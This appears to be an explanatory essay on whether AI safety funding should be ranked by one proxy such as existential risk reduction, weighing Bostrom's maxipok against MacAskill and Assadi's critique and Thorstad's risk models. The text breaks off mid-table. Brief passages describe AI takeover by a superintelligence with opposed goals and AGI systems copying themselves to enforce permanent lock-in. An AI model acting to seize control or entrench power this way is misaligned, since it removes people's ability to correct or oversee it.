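# Should AI safety work be directed by a single proxy for long-term value?

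## What it means to direct AI safety work by one proxy

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who fund or work on it have to choose among very different projects. Some want to choose by a single measure, usually how much a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. The idea comes from longtermism, the view that today's decisions should be judged in large part by their effects on the far future. Critics of the measure include other longtermists, who think it leaves out too much.

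A funder with $30 million might receive three proposals. One team wants to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Another wants to stop AI from helping a small group seize power and keep it. A third wants to develop policy on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own), including what legal rights they should have. Each team can describe what success would look like, but not in a common unit, so the funder would like one number that puts all three on the same scale.

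It is reasonable for the funder to want such a number. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and publishes a ranked list of world problems, points out that someone who refuses to compare problems still ends up favouring some over others, only with less thought. But the funder can't measure how well the next million years will go, so the number has to be a proxy, which is a quantity that stands in for what one cares about because it is easier to estimate or act on.

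### From longtermism to maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines the strong form of longtermism as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. The argument usually starts from the number of people who might live. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* calculates, using admittedly oversimplified figures, that there would be a million future generations if Earth stayed habitable for 100 million years, with one generation per century.

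Expected value is the value at stake multiplied by the change in probability, so on those figures a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth as much as one entire generation of lives. This calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise last the whole period, that future lives count as much as present ones and that they are worth living. Weakening any of these assumptions lowers the result, but it could fall a long way and still be large. This is why even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly score very highly, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

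The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. If a war kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, the loss to those now alive is nearly as great as if the war had killed everyone. But if we count future generations, the war that kills everyone is far worse.

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives examples of existential catastrophes that humanity survives. A global totalitarian regime might take hold and never end. Or a superintelligent AI with goals opposed to ours could take over and create a future of almost no value, while conserving *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas.

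The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced both the concept of existential risk and a rule for acting on it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He proposed the rule, which he named maxipok, for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". He defined an okay outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster".

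An outcome is "okay" if it involves no existential disaster, so turning a mediocre future into a magnificent one counts for nothing under maxipok. Bostrom called it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that aims for good enough. He distinguished it from maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst case. Because no action can rule out extinction, the worst case always includes it, and maximin would have us do whatever we would most enjoy if extinction were near.

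Bostrom also cautioned that maxipok was at best a rule of thumb, "a prima facie suggestion, rather than a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral objectives besides preventing global disaster. He offered it as a help in setting priorities. He worried that people who want to do good drift towards projects that feel rewarding, and that they neglect existential risk because the goal is abstract and nobody is suffering yet.

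Bostrom was less guarded in his next paper on the subject, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. He wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want the greatest total wellbeing and will accept any gamble that raises the expected total. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued more broadly that even fairly small reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable in expectation under many theories of value.

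Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that Bostrom had shown how much humanity's long-term potential matters. But he denied it follows that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve that potential, since a much broader class of actions may affect it too.

### What counts as AI safety work, and which proxies people use

The funder's question makes sense only if "AI safety" is read broadly, as any work meant to make the arrival of very powerful AI go well for the long term. That includes alignment and control, tests for dangerous capabilities, the prevention of catastrophic misuse, the distribution of power, and the treatment of AI systems themselves. A narrow reading covers only keeping AI systems aligned and under human control. A funder who used it to draw up the budget would exclude the proposals on concentrated power and digital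 minds before comparing them with the others.

The term "AI safety" is now used more broadly. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016, but for years its profile of the problem mainly covered AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours explains that more issues became apparent as the technology advanced. The list now has separate entries for power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration. Its "emerging priorities" include the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI bit by bit. Few people work on the newer areas. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, compared with tens on each of many other AI risks.

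They are also less settled. The forum post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes how even people who agree that concentrated power is a serious problem may have different events in mind. Some fear that the head of an AI company will take over the world, some fear that a head of state will, and others expect economic forces to empower a few people who never set out to rule anyone. A funder who asks how much a grant lowers "the risk of power concentration" needs to ask which of these the grant is supposed to prevent.

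At least five quantities serve as the single number, and they don't all treat the three proposals alike.

- Existential risk is the most inclusive. All three proposals can score on it, though work on power counts only so far as it prevents a permanent and drastic loss, and the same goes for work on digital minds.
- Extinction risk is narrower. It was the target of the statement that, as 80,000 Hours recounts, hundreds of AI scientists and other notable figures signed in 2023, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. An everlasting dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive does not register on this measure.
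- The survival of human-originating civilisation sounds like extinction risk in other words, and it isn't. If AI systems killed every human being and carried on by themselves, a civilisation of human origin would still exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a rule aimed only at this kind of survival would not lead to work on AI alignment.
- The probability of AI takeover is the chance that AI systems seize control from people. It includes takeovers that leave humanity alive. A coup by human beings with AI help falls outside it.
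- "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. People who quote a figure often mean different outcomes, and such differences of definition can reorder a list of priorities.

P(doom) has a further drawback for the funder. To decide on a grant, the funder needs to know what difference the grant would make, and an estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 10% doesn't include that. Any of the other four proxies has the same drawback when someone states it as a level. Bostrom took this into account when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and our actions can change that probability significantly.

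### Five steps from a value to a grant

To get from what the funder cares about to a set of payments, the funder has to do five things.

1. Settle on a value. Suppose it is how good the long-term future will be for everyone who lives in it.
2. Choose a proxy for that value, here the reduction in existential risk. The case for this substitution leans on an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* labels Dichotomy, that possible futures fall sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.
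3. Estimate how far each proposal would move the proxy.
4. Rank the proposals by those estimates, usually per dollar or per person.
5. Allocate the money.

Estimates of existential risk rest on judgement, because existential catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. In 2002, Bostrom described it as his subjective opinion that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be misguided. For particular problems, people commonly break the estimate into importance (how much solving the problem would matter), tractability (how far extra resources would advance it) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing).

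Rankings are therefore uncertain too. When Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life might go extinct in a sudden disaster, he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order of its current list is wrong in at least some ways. It still thinks ranking problems is worthwhile, because it estimates that extra work on the most pressing ones can do 100 to 1,000 times as much good as extra work on many familiar social causes.

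That list also shows that a single ranking doesn't require a single proxy. 80,000 Hours gives existential risk great weight, but it judges problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and it lists factory farming and global health on the same page as AI takeover. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists. 80,000 Hours says that if transformative AI arrived by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top issues even without considering future generations and animals, because of the danger to people alive today.

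An error at any step carries into the later steps. The funder might estimate perfectly how much each grant lowers existential risk and still choose badly because existential risk is a poor proxy for long-term value. The funder might also choose badly with an excellent proxy if the estimates are close to guesswork.

### The standard, the rule of thumb and the top item

People who say that existential risk should direct AI safety work may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

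The most demanding version of the claim is that the proxy is the correct standard, so that one option is better for the long-term future than another exactly when it does more to reduce existential risk. A single clear counterexample would refute this, so *Beyond Existential Risk* tests a weaker version. It considers only the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, and it compares an action's overall impact with its existential impact, which is the part of its expected value that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The weaker claim is that any action close to the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact. As an illustration of "close", the paper suggests at least 90% of the maximum overall impact and at least 88% of the maximum existential impact.

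Under this version, the best grant overall must be close to the best on existential impact, but the grant with the most existential impact can still be much worse overall. Suppose that grant A gains 100 units of expected value by lowering existential risk and has no other effect. Grant B gains 101 units in the same way but loses 50 by making the surviving future worse. A is best overall and within 1% of the top on existential impact, so the claim holds. But a funder who looked only at existential impact would pick B and get 51 units instead of 100. To choose safely by the proxy alone, the funder also needs to know that side effects like B's are rare or small.

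A more modest claim is that the proxy is a useful rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom introduced maxipok. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, because it only has to lead to better decisions than its users would otherwise make with their limited time and information. To argue against it, a critic would need to show that the exceptions are common in the choices people face, that they do a lot of harm, or that a similarly simple rule does better. The two sides can therefore easily end up arguing about different claims. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the view that existential risk reduction should be the *sole* priority of people who give equal weight to all times, and a defender can reply that Bostrom's 2002 paper doesn't make that claim. His 2003 paper is harder to defend in this way, because it gives reducing existential risk as all four of its top priorities.

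The remaining claim is that all money and people should go to whatever ranks highest by the proxy. This doesn't follow even if the proxy is a perfect standard. Suppose that the first $10 million for alignment research would cut existential risk by 3 in 100,000, and the first $10 million for work on concentrated power would cut it by 2 in 100,000. Alignment ranks higher, but the strongest alignment teams might then have the money they need, so that a second $10 million there would cut risk by only 1 in 100,000. Spending $20 million on alignment would then cut risk by 4 in 100,000, while splitting it equally between the two would cut risk by 5 in 100,000, so a funder who strictly follows the proxy would split the money.

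80,000 Hours ranks problems by how pressing they are, but tells its readers that they shouldn't all work on the top one. Returns diminish as more people join a field, and people who explore a new area learn things that others can use. 80,000 Hours also thinks personal fit can outweigh the ranking, because someone may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them better, even if the problem is less pressing.

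## When reducing existential risk stands in for long-term value

A grant can raise the expected value of the long-term future by making an existential catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. A funder who uses existential risk as the proxy counts only the change in the chance of catastrophe. This does little harm if grants can't do much to improve a future that avoids catastrophe, but a lot if they can. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses a short formula to separate the two effects.

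### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Call P the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If we count a catastrophe as worth zero, the expected value of the future is P times K. Now compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the funder simply wastes the money. The gain from x is:

PxKx − PbKb

We can subtract PxKb and add it back without changing the total, which lets us rewrite the gain as:

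(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The existential impact is (Px − Pb)Kb, the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value a catastrophe-free future would have had without the action. The trajectory impact is Px(Kx − Kb), the change in that value multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action. If an action changes both P and K, part of the gain comes from the two changes combined, which the formula counts as trajectory impact. For a single grant, which changes both by tiny amounts, it hardly matters which term includes that part.

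MacAskill and Assadi describe a hypothetical case, which they call Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

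If we set the value of the future without a world government at 1 and ignore all other risks, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × −0.05 = −0.05. The overall gain is −0.04, so forming the government is a mistake. Following Maxipok would still mean forming it, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

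Maxipok would give the right answer if the extinction risk were 10%. Forming the same government would then be worthwhile, because expected value would be 0.95 with it and 0.90 without it. A measure that removes a risk completely is worth taking when the share of future value it loses is smaller than the risk. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate a figure like the 5% loss here, but a funder who looks only at risk never makes the comparison.

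### Beckstead's trajectory changes and Bostrom's answer

Beckstead's 2013 essay had already argued that longtermists were neglecting the second term. He used "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how the world develops. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but he thought there were smaller ones. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so soon afterwards, so his work only sped things up. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else, and the document is now hard to amend.

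People in the future will be able to fix most of the problems we leave them. Beckstead worried about the problems they won't fix, either because their values have changed and they no longer see a problem, or because a bad standard has become too expensive to replace.

Beckstead denied that reducing existential risk must come first, because the astronomical value of the future also multiplies the benefit of every other trajectory change. Although preventing extinction is better than making the future a millionth better, a project with a 10% chance of making the future a millionth better is worth about ten times as much as one that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100 million. He concluded that what matters most is making the path-dependent parts of the far future go well, whether or not that means preventing a catastrophe. He thought this favoured broad work, such as improving education and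 political systems, because it is hard to predict which events will have lasting effects.

In an email that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom replied that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we arrive at "maximize expected good", which gives no guidance. He also said that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, because getting stuck forever in a radically suboptimal state counts as one. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that existential risk is a useful concept to the extent that likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones. If many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, we need a more complicated calculation.

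Bostrom conceded that values and global coordination might vary continuously in some scenarios, with continuous effects on how good the future is. So he and Beckstead mostly agreed about what the question was, but disagreed about how much of the variation in future value lies between the two categories and how much lies within them.

### What Dichotomy would have to mean

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, based on the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. That difference is low or near zero in one cluster and very high in the other, with little probability in between. Dichotomy also holds that no action we take can move the future outside the two clusters.

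Dichotomy alone doesn't imply maxipok, so MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions. The first is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Trajectory impact can then make up only a very small part of an action's value. Existential impact therefore works as a proxy for long-term value, because any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best on existential impact.

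They call the assumptions fairly innocuous, but the one about differences within a cluster is stronger than it looks. Suppose bad futures are worth 0 and good futures are worth between 0.98 and 1. Moving 1 in 100,000 of probability from the bad cluster to the good one gains about 1 in 100,000. Moving the same amount from the bottom of the good cluster to the top gains about fifty times less, so trajectory impact looks negligible. But an action that made *every* good future better by 1 part in 10,000, while staying within the cluster, would gain nearly ten times as much as the reduction in risk. So the proxy works only if the improvements we could make within the good cluster are small compared with what we can gain by reducing the risk, not just compared with the gap between clusters.

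Dichotomy is hard to believe on its face. If someone became dictator of a stable global regime that never ended, the resulting society could be as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless examine three reasons for accepting Dichotomy.

### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%. Civilisations might converge because people work out what is morally right and act on it. They might also converge without moral progress, if cultural evolution pushes almost all surviving civilisations into much the same form, whether or not that form is good.

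The immortal dictator is a problem for both versions. Evolutionary pressure doesn't constrain someone with permanent and unchallenged power. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning what is good reliably changes what people want, the dictator could avoid learning it to protect their present preferences. Even without a dictator, people might never discover what is morally valuable, or earlier decisions might stop them from acting on it. Future people will probably understand cultural evolution much better than we do and could coordinate to resist it.

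A more interesting argument for convergence comes from economics. Suppose people get less satisfaction from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but the same satisfaction from every dollar they spend on moral goals. For example, someone's satisfaction might be 100 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y is the dollars they spend on moral goals. They will spend on themselves until the next dollar adds only 0.001, which happens at $100,000, and spend the rest on moral goals. Someone with $1 million would therefore spend 90% of it on moral goals, and someone with $1 billion would spend 99.99%. If future people are enormously rich, even a weak preference for doing good would lead them to spend almost all of their resources on it.

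Moral preferences aren't the only ones that stay just as strong as people get richer. Some people may want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. Others may want to be richer than everyone else. Each of them would be satisfied once they were the richest, but they can't all be the richest, so as a group they never stop wanting more. Moral preferences can also be mistaken. If people spent 99.99% of a galaxy on temples to their god, they would be doing what the argument predicts without producing much value.

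A defender could reply that people who want to do *whatever is right* will share evidence and arguments, and so will end up with similar views about what that is. This seems plausible for people who start with similar assumptions and are honest with each other. The reply doesn't work for people with more specific aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make their aims the same, however much they share. The reply also doesn't work for the dictator, who has already decided not to listen.

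### If value has an upper bound

Near-best futures may be easy to achieve, a view MacAskill and Assadi call "easy eutopia". They think the best way to defend it is to suppose that value has an upper limit. On one such view, the value of an outcome is f(total wellbeing), where f always increases but never passes a maximum. One example is tanh, which climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens out just below 1. With 3 units of total wellbeing, the value is 0.995, so going from 3 units to 3 million adds at most 0.005. If most futures without a catastrophe reach at least 3 units, then most of them are about equally good.

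An upper limit on value fits common sense better than it might seem. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Most of us wouldn't swap a guarantee of that society for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however much better it was. An upper limit also means we don't have to make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

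But the limit has to be low enough for most futures to come close to it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, the future can add little value, and the longtermist argument for preventing extinction fails. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that, on this view, today's best action depends on how much wellbeing there is elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there are vast numbers of happy aliens, anything humanity does changes a huge total only slightly, and a small part of a curve is almost a straight line. Someone who believes in an upper limit should then act much as if there were none, though they should care more about losses than gains.

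The paper's most serious objection concerns bad futures. In its example, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer horribly throughout very long lives. We could leave this future alone, or use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or produce ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the worse outcome is below 10%. (The paper reverses the probabilities here, but this doesn't affect the argument.) This seems about right, and it suggests that the value of a future has no lower limit, even if it has an upper one. Bad futures would then range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad instead of clustering near zero.

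That is a problem for the proxy as well as for Dichotomy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −5, and a good future is worth 1. Making the catastrophe less terrible, from −5 to −4, raises expected value by 0.1, as much as cutting its probability by about 1.7 percentage points. But this improvement counts as neither existential impact nor trajectory impact, because the formula treats all catastrophes as worth zero.

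MacAskill and Assadi go further, noting that humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a good society around one star is already close to the upper limit on value, then a universe full of suffering is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of such a universe would then make human survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be among the best things to do. This argument is less convincing, because people adopt an upper limit partly to stop tiny probabilities of enormous stakes from dictating what they do, and they are likely to distrust the same reasoning when the stakes are negative. The simpler point that bad futures vary a great deal is enough to undermine this defence of Dichotomy.

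### If the best uses of resources far outstrip the rest

The remaining support for Dichotomy, which doesn't need convergence or an upper limit, is the possibility that some arrangement of matter and energy produces far more value than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical arrangement "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per joule. A future in which a civilisation makes valorium would be enormously good, and all other futures would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

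To make this precise, they consider how future people are likely to use resources, and how much value each use produces per unit. The claim is that uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best produce, on average, more than a thousand times as much value as the other uses with positive value. (They leave out of the "other uses" any that come within 10% of the 99.9th percentile.)

To support this, we need to compare the best uses of matter with the likely ones. It isn't enough to say that almost all arrangements of matter are worthless, because future people won't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes working cars even though almost all ways of putting matter together fail to produce one.

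The evidence is limited and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described similar moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests people's best moments can be far better than their ordinary ones, although a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

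Our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Pleasure may behave similarly, which would make extreme experiences rarer. But some experiences could still be vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding one newborn is vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. If you would choose the first, you don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best you have had. But you may not be able to imagine the best possible experience. People didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of much more happiness.

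MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim. I put more weight than they do on how hard it is to support the thousandfold figure from human experience. But they don't need to settle whether the claim is true, because they think Dichotomy would fail even if valorium existed.

### When different groups divide the resources

Groups with different values may divide the universe between them. If the groups that make valorium control 40% of all resources, or any other share, the future gets about that share of the value it could have had. MacAskill and Assadi make the same point about convergence, since some groups may develop towards the ideal society while others never do. Individuals may also split their budgets between selfish aims, mistaken moral aims and correct ones. If value has an upper limit, a small share for good uses might be enough, but only if the other groups don't create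 terrible things with theirs.

People alive today may be able to influence these shares. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that good uses would then get 20% of resources. Raising that share to 21% gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so we would have to reduce it by 4 points to gain as much.

One reader of the paper objected that division could instead support Dichotomy. Suppose 10,000 groups get equal shares of space, and each independently has a 30% chance of using its share well. The differences between groups average out, and the overall share used well falls between 29% and 31% about 97% of the time. Futures that avoid extinction would then all be worth about the same, and surviving until the groups divide up space would matter most. With only four groups, the typical deviation from 30% would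 be about 23 percentage points, so the objection only works if there are very many groups.

It also depends on the groups choosing independently. If they inherit ideas from the same source, so that the correlation between any two groups' choices is just 0.1, the share that choose well typically deviates from its expected value by about 14 percentage points, even with 10,000 groups. An early change that raised every group's chance of choosing well from 30% to 40% would raise the expected share by the same amount. All of these groups would descend from one civilisation on one planet, so they would probably have a lot in common.

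### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

The other general objection starts from how little we know about the value of possible futures. Suppose the funder gives equal credence to two pictures, one in which every future is worth either 0 or 1, and another in which values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging the two puts half of the probability between the extremes, so the result is not dichotomous.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this reasoning is too quick. If the best futures are a thousand times better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, the case where it is true dominates the average, and the funder should mostly act as if it were true. So they ask whether the considerations that support Dichotomy also imply higher stakes.

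Someone might argue that if societies don't converge, there are no objective moral truths, and that much less is at stake without them. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such truths could exist without convergence, because people might ignore them or irrevocably commit their resources before hearing them. They address the upper limit on value by trying five ways of putting different theories of value on a common scale, such as assuming that all theories agree on the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. None of the five makes the best futures better if value has a low upper limit than if it doesn't.

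Valorium is harder to dismiss, because on two of the five scales the best futures are much better if valorium exists. But the same reasoning applies to theories that posit more than a thousandfold advantage. The funder might give 1% credence to a thousandfold advantage, 0.1% to a hundred-thousandfold one and 0.01% to a ten-billionfold one. Multiplying each advantage by its credence gives 10, 100 and 1 million, so the most extreme theory dominates, and a still more extreme one could dominate it in turn. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that something is wrong with the method.

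The funder still can't infer that trajectory impact is large. With 90% credence in Dichotomy and similar stakes whether or not it holds, the funder should divide the value of most trajectory improvements by ten. A project that would make a non-dichotomous future better by 1 part in 1,000 would then be worth about 1 part in 10,000. That is over three times the gain from cutting existential risk by 3 in 100,000, but only if the funder has good reason to believe the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

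### Does anything except catastrophe last?

One can defend maxipok without Dichotomy. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values may matter enormously at the time, but perhaps their effects fade over millions of years and only catastrophes make a permanent difference. MacAskill and Assadi call this "persistence skepticism".

Under this defence, even global dictatorships fade away, so the only event with permanent effects is the end of human-originating civilisation. The resulting rule is to maximise the chance that this civilisation survives. That rule wouldn't favour work on AI alignment, which Toby Ord ranked as the highest priority in his book *The Precipice*, because a civilisation made up only of AI systems would count as surviving. Anyone who uses this argument to defend directing AI safety work by existential risk would therefore have to give up much of that work.

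MacAskill and Assadi also think the argument is wrong, because of lock-in. They judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. One involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A government could have AGI systems enforce a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, these systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the originals.

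The other way is through settling space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and because defenders could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. The first groups to settle them might then keep them permanently. Less permanent events could matter by leading to either outcome. For example, a dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI within those twenty.

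Trajectory impact matters on this scale only if lock-in is close to perfect. Suppose a regime has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, perhaps because its AI enforcers learn something that changes how they interpret their goals. It would last a million years on average, which is 1% of the future if the future lasts 100 million years. If the world government in the earlier case lasted only that long, and value were spread evenly over time, the loss from it would fall from 5% of the future to 0.05%. The overall gain would be 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0095, so following maxipok would have been right. Existential catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent totalitarianism, also matter on this scale only if they are almost perfectly locked in, and the benefits of preventing extinction shrink if a later disaster is likely to cause it anyway.

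### Maxipok as a heuristic

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to calling maxipok "false" (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He regards it as a heuristic that should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives.

By this standard, Strong World Government only slightly weakens the case for maxipok. It proves that maxipok can go wrong, which Bostrom had accepted from the start, but it doesn't show how often real decisions are like that. Cotton-Barratt also complains that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger principle than many supporters of maxipok would accept, and then recommend alternatives without showing that people who pursued them would do better. For example, MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists should work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of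 the future by at least 0.1%. That may be a good idea, but it is harder to apply than maxipok, and people could make enough mistakes applying it that they would do better with the cruder rule.

He thinks a weaker version of Dichotomy might be enough. If most of the harmful things we could predictably lock in would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, then most harmful lock-ins are existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

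Even if most possible lock-ins are severe, how well the proxy works depends on how likely the milder ones are. Suppose there are ten possible lock-ins, eight of which would each destroy 95% of future value and two of which would each destroy 30%. If all ten are equally likely, the eight severe ones account for 93% of the expected loss, and a funder who ignores the other two doesn't miss much. But if each of the milder ones is ten times as likely as each severe one, the severe ones account for only 56%.

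If the wrong laws on digital minds would permanently destroy over 90% of the value of the future, then the proposal to work on better laws reduces existential risk, and the proxy counts it. If the wrong laws would destroy 20%, the same work may not count at all. The funder therefore has to estimate how bad the outcome would be before knowing whether existential risk is a suitable measure for that proposal.

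Maxipok may still be easier to agree on than the alternatives. Rival governments could all promise not to do things that might end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This is a good reason to base a treaty on existential risk, but a weaker reason for a single funder to focus on it, because a funder can consider a grant's other effects without anyone else's agreement.

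## Why equal reductions in risk can differ in value

Two grants might each lower the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by one percentage point. A funder who ranks grants by how much they reduce existential risk gives them the same score, but the grants can differ in value because the value of each reduction depends on what happens if humanity survives. Survival might bring a few more centuries of danger or millions of years of safety, and those years might be good or bad.

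### If the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what a risk reduction is worth, using a simple model from Toby Ord. Each century of human life has value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it reaches the end of it. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

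At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. The gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains 0.5v whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of that risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

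This is why a higher risk doesn't by itself make reducing it more valuable. If the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, so it is worth a tenth as much if the risk is ten times higher (0.05v at 20% risk, compared with 0.5v at 2%). Each point probably costs less when risk is high, since going from 20% to 19% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. If the same money always buys the same proportional cut, the lower cost of each point exactly offsets its lower value.

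Other changes to the model add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at 20% risk, compared with 49,950v at 0.2%. Even a lasting reduction adds less value than one might expect. In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, titotal points out that an AI system that permanently cut the risk from 20% to 10% per century would only raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

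In this model, two grants that each cut this century's total risk by one percentage point are worth the same, because survival leads to the same future either way. Equal reductions differ in value when the grants lead to different futures after survival, or when they lower risk in different centuries.

### A time of perils

The value of reducing risk changes completely if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Say the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. A 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains:

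0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000v = 20v

With a constant risk, the same cut gains 0.1v, which is 200 times less.

The hypothesis produces results like this only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value of the same 10% cut under different assumptions, with a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts. The one-century figures come from applying Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own.

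| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

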